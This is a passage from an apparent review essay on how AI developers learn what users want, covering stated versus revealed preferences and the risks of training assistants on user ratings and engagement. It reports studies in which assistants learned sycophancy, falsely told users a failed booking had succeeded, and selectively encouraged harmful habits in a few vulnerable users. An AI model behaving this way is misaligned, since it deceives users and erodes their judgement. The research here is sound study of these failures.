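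The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two agent products passed 10 million weekly users in July 2026. That is about 1% of the number who use ChatGPT. A fair number of people hand work to agents, then, but the figure doesn't show that they do so because they can walk away. They might be just as keen on an agent that finished the same job in ten seconds while they watched. To test this, researchers would have to give people agents that do equally good work and vary only whether the user has to stay.

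With agents, asynchronous use also no longer requires typing. Fortune (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT Voice that lets a user start several jobs aloud and keep talking while agents do them. In OpenAI's example of a work trip, ChatGPT checks the calendar, searches the inbox for flight changes and prepares notes, all "while you make coffee". The user gives the instructions live, but can do other things while the agents work.

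### Why "text is better" would repeat the mistake

Nielsen predicted in the 1990s that people and computers would exchange much more data, but he notes that the main interface turned out to be "the lowest-bandwidth input device imaginable: an empty text field". Neither this nor the history of texting shows that developers should build for typing. That conclusion would replace one ranking of media with another, and the evidence that undermines "richer is better" undermines the new ranking too.

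Nielsen estimates that about half of adults in rich countries have low literacy and struggle to put what they want into writing. The Decoder reports that in the American survey, spoken use was more common in lower-income households (76%) and among non-white users (83%). These groups were small in a sample of 500, and the survey doesn't explain the difference, but removing voice would affect some groups more than others.

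Typing is also impossible in some situations. Yocco, in *Matching AI Modality To User Intent*, recommends voice for people whose hands or eyes are busy, such as a technician in thick gloves at the top of a power line, and warns that noise and the presence of other people limit its use. This is a designer's advice and not a test, but the glove example is convincing. Habits may also be changing. *Tanti preferiscono parlarci, con le AI* (Il Post, 2026) reports that more people are giving AI spoken instructions, especially at work, where the presence of colleagues might have been expected to stop them.

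None of this means we can safely assume that people will prefer voice. Royle's *Gen Alpha won't write emails when they join the workforce in 2030* describes a forecast by London School of Economics researchers that voice notes will make the keyboard practically obsolete by 2030. Molnar was just as sure that the Picturephone would succeed, and it failed.

Neither ranking would help much in the invented example of Ana. Speech to a machine was worth 1 to her, the same as text, because it was rich but gave her no control. Suppose a new voice mode waits while she thinks, which adds half a unit of control. At home, speech is now worth 1.5, and she chooses it over typing 62% of the time. On a crowded bus, where strangers can hear her, exposure subtracts 1, so speech is worth only 0.5 and she chooses it 38% of the time. An assistant that had learned about her only on the bus would conclude that she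 prefers to type, and might stop offering voice mode at home.

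## Do statements or choices say more about what users want from AI?

If Ana has only used an assistant by typing on the bus, its developer could ask her whether she wants voice mode at home. But people don't always choose what they say they want, so the developer must decide how much weight to give her answer. Several recent studies compare what people say they want from AI with what they choose or rate highly. Past choices tended to predict later choices slightly better than general statements did. However, specific requests were more informative than general priorities. The studies also judged every method by people's later choices or ratings, which gives choices an advantage.

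### What people said and what they rated

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries what they wanted from AI and then had them use it. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was that an AI model be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held about six conversations each, some on any subject they liked and others about their values or something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

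After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite of the first answers had done on the same qualities, and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with the priorities participants had stated in the survey.

When people's ratings don't match what they say they want, they may not know what they like, or the researcher may be measuring the wrong thing. Suppose Ana says she wants factual answers but gives high ratings to answers with few numbers in them. She has contradicted herself only if numbers are what make an answer factual. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to separate these explanations using 29,347 answers that 1,396 of the participants had rated.

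They measured each of seven qualities in three ways. The simplest is a text proxy, a single property of the answer that a computer can find. For "factual and informative", it is the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, leaving out words that start a sentence. For safety, it is the number of cautions and caveats.

The second measure, a lens composite, combines twelve properties of the text, including its length and whether it has lists. Each property counts according to how well it predicts that people will call an answer factual, or safe, or creative. (The name comes from a theory of judgement in which people infer a quality they can't see from cues they can.)

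The third depends only on which model wrote the answer. An answer scores high for factuality if other participants generally found that model factual, even if this answer is wrong.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. Most participants had rated nearly every quality as important, with averages of 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factuality, so the researchers looked at which qualities each person rated above the others. The last column of the table shows how many extra points people gave for a typical increase in a quality if they placed it one standard deviation higher among their priorities. The figures are averages over the seven qualities.

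| Measure | How it scores an answer for factuality | Extra rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Counts figures and capitalised words | 0.08 |
| Lens composite | Combines the properties that make people call an answer factual | 0.42 |
| Model profile | Uses other people's opinion of the model | 0.93 |

The first figure could easily be due to chance, but the other two are very unlikely to be. So stated priorities matched ratings when the researchers measured qualities as people perceive them, but not when they counted words.

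The text proxies failed mostly because they were poor measures of what people perceive. The count of figures and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual participants found an answer, as were caveats to how safe they found it. But participants did find longer answers more factual. Someone who cares about facts may therefore favour long answers and ignore figures, and a researcher who counts figures will wrongly conclude that this person's stated priority has no bearing on their choices.

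The model profiles might measure little more than whether a model is good, because participants who found a model factual usually found it helpful and well written too. To check, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different quality, and the average fell from 0.93 to −0.06. People who cared about creativity apparently favoured models that others found creative in particular. But part of the profiles' advantage may come from averaging many people's opinions, which makes them less noisy than a count of words in one short answer.

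The effect is also small. The best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, and knowing someone's priorities accounts for about one point of that in some cases.

### Why requests for shorter answers were more informative

Chen and colleagues found that length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other property they measured, but the survey had never asked about it. Among answers to the same message, a typical increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals or reminders that "I'm an AI" with ratings 2.1 points lower. These were omitted features, in the terms used for Ana's helpline.

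However, some participants brought up length themselves in their comments. Using simple rules to search the text, Chen and colleagues found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

For someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations, the estimated reward for length is 6.2 points lower than for someone who never did, enough to cancel the usual reward of 5.6 points. Few participants can have asked that consistently, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond most of the data. The difference was smaller but still clear, at 3.5 points, when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. An earlier request therefore helped predict how the same person would rate answers to a new question.

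Surprisingly, users' requests had no detectable link with ratings in the same conversation. Perhaps users who ask for a shorter answer have often just picked a long one because it was the best available.

The search rules were also crude. An independent coder who read a sample of the comments agreed with about three-quarters of the requests the rules had found, but the rules had missed roughly four out of five requests. So the analysis treated many people who had complained about length as if they hadn't. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell which way this biases the result.

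Requests probably worked better than priorities because they name the specific property a user wants changed. If Ana says she wants helpful answers, a developer has to guess whether she finds long or short ones more helpful, but "keep it shorter" leaves much less to guess. Once Chen and colleagues knew what people had requested, the order in which those people ranked their priorities added no detectable information about how they would treat length.

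But participants stated their priorities before using any of the models and wrote their requests afterwards, so the requests may have been better because they were specific or because people had learned something by then. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask both kinds of question before the conversations start, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

When participants said they had picked an answer because it was factual, they had usually also rated it as factual, but their reasons had very little to do with anything the computer measured in the text. So if Ana explains why she liked an answer, a developer will learn what she thought of it, but probably won't learn that its length impressed her. Participants gave their reasons and opinions at the same time, which may have made the two match more closely.

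### Why personal information hardly improved predictions

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model given no information about the individual was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. That gain came from people's comments on their other conversations. Their apparent taste for particular AI models helped about as much, but less reliably.

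None of the four ways of adding people's stated priorities detectably improved the predictions. Using each person's other ratings to learn how much they rewarded features such as length and lists didn't help either, and adding demographics and experience with AI made the predictions worse. A better statistical method that used no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

People want different things. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people give to length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation across people of 0.17 (in units that adjust for how widely each person spreads their ratings). If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven rates longer answers lower.

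Those people were hard to identify. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, with at most four answers to compare at the start of each. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations in which people really did differ by the estimated amount gave correlations nearly as low. People's tastes also varied with what they were doing. For example, they favored longer answers more strongly after writing a long message or raising a controversial subject. Six conversations are too few to separate a person's lasting taste from this variation, so the 0.13 points are weak evidence of what an assistant could learn over a year of daily use.

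The data are also older than the 2026 analysis. Participants gave their ratings in November and December 2023, and the researchers had told the models of that time to keep their answers to 50 words. A preference for 80-word answers over 40-word ones may not extend to a choice between 400 and 800 words.

### Do people still want what they said they wanted?

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the participants back in September 2025 for *PRISM-X*, and 530 returned. By then 32.3% of them used AI models every day, up from 5.3% two years earlier. The researchers showed them their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed the descriptions still reflected what they wanted. Nearly half made edits, mostly small ones. This suggests general preferences are fairly stable, although it's easy to agree with something sensible you wrote yourself.

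Each participant then talked to four versions of an AI model without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, small by current standards. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's 2023 ratings, and the third on the same ratings with an adjustment for each individual. The fourth had a written description of the participant in its instructions.

The table shows how often people preferred each version's first answer and how they rated whole conversations with it compared with the ordinary model. Choosing at random would give each version 25% of first-answer preferences.

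| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, adjusted to the person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | n/a |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from other people's ratings, and the individual adjustment added only about 1.5 points out of 100. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result, but the two studies share participants, so they aren't fully independent.

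The bottom row is weak evidence against stated preferences, because the written descriptions are a poor test of them. Half the participants got a description based only on facts such as age and employment, while the rest got a summary that drew on their past ratings as well as their statements. The models given these descriptions also wrote the shortest answers, averaging 262 characters at first, against 306 for the ordinary model and 355 for the two trained on ratings. Much of the penalty disappeared once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. They also caution that descriptions probably work better with larger models and more careful instructions.

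### Learning a reader's taste from 100 choices

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected many more choices from each person. Sixty readers first answered a survey about how much and why they read, which genres they like and what they value in a text. They then chose one passage from each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from novels, poems, amateur stories and AI-written fiction. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining ten with 75.8% accuracy, while the best model that used survey answers to tell readers apart reached about 63%.

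The comparison isn't fair, even though it looks like a clear win for choices. The researchers tested the personal model on the same ten pairs after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. Someone who guessed at random on ten pairs, ten separate times, would average about 74% on the best attempt. Successive rounds of training resemble each other, so keeping the best result presumably raised the model's score by less than it would raise a random guesser's, but it could still account for much of the gap.

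Methods without this boost show little or no gap. A simpler statistical model scored about 62% using a reader's own choices, roughly the same as the best survey-based model. The language model o4-mini scored 61.4% whether it had only a reader's survey answers and demographics or a profile based on 90 of the reader's choices.

Even the tie doesn't show that the survey answers helped. Without any information about the readers, o4-mini could predict which passage the majority would prefer about as well as the best trained model, so it may have relied mostly on what readers in general like. With only 60 readers, a model also has few examples of how, say, a fondness for crime novels relates to a choice between two poems. Chung and colleagues list several possible reasons for their result, including the small number of readers, gaps in the survey, and conflicts between people's statements and their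 choices.

### Choosing lotteries or writing instructions

A survey limits people to the questions on it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) instead let people write instructions in their own words and gave them a financial reason to write good ones. First, 267 US adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. While able to review those choices, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar pairs, and whose choices might determine their bonus. They then made their own choices in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions.

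One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, saw only a participant's earlier choices and correctly predicted 74% of the new ones. Another saw only the instructions and predicted 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the participant predicted 65%, so the instructions improved prediction about two-thirds as much as the earlier choices did.

Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the more difficult pairs. Two choices from easy pairs raised accuracy only to 68%. People mostly agree on easy pairs, so those choices reveal little about them.

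Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. They had Claude write instructions based on each participant's 13 choices. An agent that followed these instructions got 73%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the score of the agent that saw the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were also longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the participants' own.

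This shows that written instructions can hold most of the useful information, but not that participants had a clear rule in mind and failed to express it, because Claude's instructions summarized their choices. A participant may have had no rule until someone described her choices to her. The result also depended on which model wrote the instructions, since those GPT-5.4 wrote from the same choices did no better than people's own.

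Participants also had to decide whether a third agent should receive their choices or their instructions. Leaving out ties, only 56% picked the method that worked better for them, which could be chance. But this figure may understate how well people judge. With 13 questions, a single answer changes an agent's score by 7.7 points, while the average gap between the methods was 3 points. For many participants, one method must have come out ahead by luck, which nobody could have predicted. Participants' expectations are better evidence of misjudgement. Those who preferred to send instructions expected them to work better, but on average their choices would have worked better for them too.

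### When the yardstick is another choice

Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if the participant later made the same choice. If a participant repeats a mistake, an agent that copies it gets a point, and an agent that follows her instructions to avoid it loses one.

Some of the study's lotteries were designed to bring out a well-known inconsistency. For example, a person might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30 (the chances come from the study, but the prizes are invented). The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so according to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, she should choose the same prize in both pairs.

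Three-quarters of the participants showed at least one inconsistency of this general kind. Each additional inconsistency lowered the accuracy of the agent given instructions by 4.1 points, but lowered the accuracy of the agent given choices by only 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more inconsistencies have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But some of them may have written down a rule they wanted to follow and then broken it.

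In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found evidence that people want to follow such rules. They asked participants which rules their decisions should satisfy, then let them reconsider any lottery choices that broke those rules. Many changed their choices to follow the rules. The question isn't settled, because people may also break the rules intentionally and stand by their choices, as *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out.

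Suppose a participant makes ten new choices and would change two of them on reflection. An agent that copies all ten scores 100%, while an agent that chooses as she would on reflection scores 80%. If the researchers let her reconsider before scoring the agents, the scores would be reversed.

Repeated mistakes probably don't explain the whole three-point gap. Past choices also did better on the easy pairs, by 99% to 95%, where the usual choice was plainly sensible, so some instructions must have been unclear or incomplete. Still, the three-point gap is small enough for the standard of comparison to matter, and Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices diverge, for example because of present bias.

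The PRISM and LiteraryTaste analyses have the same limitation because they test predictions against ratings or choices. An assistant that predicted Kumar and Epley's students would rather email an old friend than call would have done well by that standard, even though the students who called felt closer to their friends.

### What each kind of evidence is good for

People's stated general priorities can help a developer choose between models that people perceive differently, but they are a poor guide to particular features or to timing. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have AI help them answer. Their choices depended mainly on how much effort a reply would take, and urgency made no overall difference. Yet when they ranked the reasons afterwards, urgency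 came first. A rule based on those rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, and a rule based on the choices predicted 61.3%.

Lai and colleagues conclude that relying on what users say misleads designers, but their comparison exaggerates the problem. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average, yet the researchers' rule weighted urgency at 40% and effort at 30%. The competing rule also had an advantage because it was tested on the same choices it was based on. People do seem to overrate urgency, but a designer who asked them about specific emails might get much better answers.

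A concrete request is the best evidence of what a user wants from the feature it names. But such requests are rare, a general problem that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, so developers can't assume that silent users are content. Asking users directly about response length would reach more of them. Even a clear request may apply only to one kind of task, since someone who wants a shorter recipe may still want a long explanation of her tax bill.

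Ratings can reveal features that influence people but that nobody mentions. In PRISM-X, ratings from many people improved the models even for users whose own tastes were hard to estimate. But a rating records a person's impression of an answer, usually before they have acted on it, and training on ratings can reward whatever makes a good impression.

Usage is the hardest signal to interpret. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues recorded which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The favourites inferred from these signals matched people's explicit judgements only about 30% to 39% of the time, when chance would give 25%. Ratings and the amount people said they would pay agreed 72.3% of the time. Someone may write a lot to a model because she likes it or because it keeps misunderstanding her. Participants also had to talk to all four models, so usage may be more informative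 in everyday life, where people can stop using a model.

People also prefer to be asked what they want. On a 100-point acceptability scale, PRISM-X participants gave an average of 74.2 to methods that use their ratings or stated preferences, and 52.5 to methods that infer what they want from things like their chat history or psychological traits.

Developers who collect several kinds of evidence about what users want must still decide what an assistant should do when the evidence conflicts. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both a participant's choices and her instructions. When the two favored different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time, so the same person could get a different decision depending on the model.

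## What goes wrong when assistants are trained on what users reward?

Developers can find out within seconds whether someone likes an answer, but it may take weeks to find out whether the answer helped. An assistant trained on the quick measure learns to give answers that people like immediately. Those answers are often good, but when they aren't, developers may not notice because they are checking the same measure they trained the assistant to improve. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in tests, then began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users.

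### From hearts to behaviour

The clearest account of how user feedback shapes an assistant's behaviour is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), in which Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained an assistant on the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. Only about one answer in a thousand got a heart, but hearts are easy to interpret, and new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week.

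The researchers first collected a million examples from real conversations, chosen so that 10% of the answers had hearts. They used these to train a reward model to estimate the chance that a user would give an answer a heart. They had the assistant write four answers to each prompt, scored them, and adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training also used two other reward models, based on expert judgements of helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers varied only the weight on hearts and tested the resulting assistants on real users.

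| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The method led people to give more hearts, but by at most about 28 per 100,000 answers, so the researchers still had no reaction to nearly all answers. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

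Users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this link, and the assistant trained with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Farewells had accompanied satisfaction in the original data, but after training they no longer reliably did. The analyst in Ana's helpline example made the same sort of mistake about richness.

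The reward model also tended to give low scores to proper refusals, which users seldom give a heart, and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to correct the scoring of refusals, and they recommend using hearts only alongside checks on facts and helpfulness.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate people more than they deserve. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), biased comparisons produce a biased reward model, which then leads the assistant to agree more often. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises the argument, this depends on whether, among the answers the assistant already gives, agreeable ones tend to earn higher rewards.

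An invented example shows how much a slight bias can grow. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that challenges them. Under the logistic rule, the agreeable answer scores ln(55/45) higher, or about 0.2. Developers usually penalise an assistant for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. With the standard penalty, the best the assistant can do is to multiply its odds of agreeing by

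e^(gap / λ)

where a smaller λ means a weaker penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold. An assistant that used to agree half the time will now agree 88% of the time, although barely more than half the raters wanted it to.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a constraint that stops training from increasing agreement with users and otherwise changes the result as little as possible. That would help if the assistant agreed with users about as much as it should before training.

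Users can also reward behavior that nobody would want on reflection. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that people like validation, rate answers before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything an assistant does. In one experiment, an assistant's ticket-booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim the booking had gone through.

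In another experiment, the assistant gave advice in a therapy-like setting, and some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did so, it learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encourage their habits, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Language models played the users, so these experiments don't show how often real feedback has such effects. But they do show why a good average rating is little reassurance, since the few users being harmed may be giving top marks.

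### Why people may use something more and gain less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how usage can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. Usage might seem a better guide than a quick reaction, since people presumably won't spend hours on something that does nothing for them. But they compare the platform to a party host who finds an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest who emptied it may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

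In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. The forward-looking self decides whether to open the app. After each item in the feed, the user continues automatically if the item appealed to the impulsive self. If it didn't, the forward-looking self decides whether to stop.

Let v be the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while she is still interested, and W the value of doing something else. After each item, she stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self takes over with probability p.

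A session then has two phases. While she is interested, she sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but sees another p/(1 − p) items on average before she can, and loses W on each. Adding the phases gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

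| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.833 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average session from five items to six, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. A platform that sees only session length can't tell which it has built. If it keeps making the feed harder to put down, sessions keep getting longer until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p varies, engagement peaks exactly where her net value reaches zero.

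High engagement isn't always a bad sign, since people also finish healthy food such as salads. Content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable. If its value to the user (v) rises by 0.8 times its pull (p), she is best off when p is 0.5, with six items per session and a net value of 3.5. A platform that maximised engagement would go past that point to sessions of about 11 items, where her net value is zero.

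In the model, the forward-looking self's preferences count as the user's real ones. That seems right for chips, but people also make plans that are too strict and are glad to have broken them. The model also fits a feed better than an assistant, because an assistant's users normally have to ask for something before they get more. Meta's assistants trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, so training on reactions can shorten conversations, whereas training on time spent would presumably lengthen them.

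In the model, returning to the app is a better sign of value than staying on it, because the forward-looking self decides whether to open it. OpenAI takes a similar view in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it says it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came for, and that it tracks whether they return. But returning shows only that the net value is above zero; the user in the fourth row, for example, would come back every day for a gain of 0.2.

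### What people say they want in a feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based feed gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, based on its predictions of replies, retweets and other engagement. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw the tweets from both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

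Readers valued the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but valued its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents. In Twitter's own earlier tests, people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed. So time on the site and readers' own judgments both favored that feed overall, but they disagreed about political tweets in particular.

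The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly 20, that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed that follows stated preferences might therefore be more pleasant but also do more to confirm what people already believe.

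Nobody used this third feed, and with only 20 tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from political opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they reduced attacks on the other side without showing people more from their own. So stated preferences may need to be combined with another standard, even when people state them about specific tweets.

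Predicting behaviour better doesn't seem to close the gap. Stanford (2026) describes a newer study of the same site, now called X, which found that the feed moves further from users' stated values as the algorithm gets better at predicting what they do.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. It was already training its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

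OpenAI's usual evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to go by the users' reactions instead.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. They also said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version each day.

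OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Users quickly complained about unearned praise. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

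The people who complained publicly about the update may not have been typical users. When OpenAI introduced the less validating GPT-5 that August, other users complained that it was cold. The withdrawal of the update shows that OpenAI judged the behaviour to be bad for people, but it doesn't show that most of them disliked it.

The rise in daily returns is harder to explain with the two-selves model, in which people come back only if they expect to gain. Perhaps the test was too short for them to tire of compliments, or perhaps opening ChatGPT can itself be an impulse. Either way, OpenAI didn't learn of the problem from the data on returns.

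OpenAI later said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. But the pressure to please users remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### How much flattery do people want?

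In a survey cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expect from AI. The paper's own experiments suggest that people don't always enjoy it. Naveed and Fain assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of an assistant and had them discuss public policy or get feedback on emails they had written. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be more sycophantic, and one to be less sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

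In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The accurate version still got 81.9% right, the ordinary one 59.6%, and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. But participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and it didn't lead to better emails. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, but each study had only about 50 people per version, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

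In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants talk to three unlabeled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%. These participants were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. If a developer made the sycophantic assistant everyone's default, nearly half of these participants would get an assistant they hadn't chosen.

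People don't always prefer more flattery, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices about investments, sharing money and other matters, some of them after talking to a chatbot. People found a more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like.

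Training on ratings might not increase flattery without limit. But flattery could still settle at a level that leaves users worse off, since in Naveed and Fain's tests the ordinary assistant gave in to pressure far more often than the accurate one.

### What flattery does to judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts and found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic assistant or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, a figure from the preprint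 by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

If Ana talked over last year's quarrel with such an assistant, she might give it a high rating and put off ringing her brother. The developer would see the rating but not her brother's view of the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions, not their actions, and some participants may have been in the right. But the effects were larger in experiments with imaginary conflicts, where other people had already judged the participant's side to be wrong.

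Conlon and Schwardmann's results appear to show the opposite. Before each decision, they asked people which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot flattered people and offered more arguments for their side, yet those who talked to it moved away from their initial leaning compared with people who had no chatbot. They also chose more accurately when a decision had a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who had tried to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to strengthen people's initial leanings.

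Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more flattering, people stayed closer to their initial leaning, as Cheng's results would suggest. A flattering assistant can therefore be better than none and still worse than a franker one. The subject probably matters too, since a chatbot can supply facts about investing but has only one side of a family quarrel.

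Flattery may also have effects that ratings of single conversations don't pick up. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom talked to one of the three kinds of assistant every other day. After each session, users of the sycophantic assistant felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one, so a developer who trained on those ratings would have chosen the sycophantic assistant. But over the three weeks, its users were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, the researchers had planned this measure only as exploratory, and people spent no less time with others.

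### Learning from live conversations

Developers have good reasons to keep using this kind of data. Users supply it free and in huge quantities, and it may help an assistant adapt to each of them. Han and colleagues note that paid experts follow guidelines that may not reflect what ordinary users care about. Their reward model also predicted users' reactions well. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant that hadn't been trained on hearts, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

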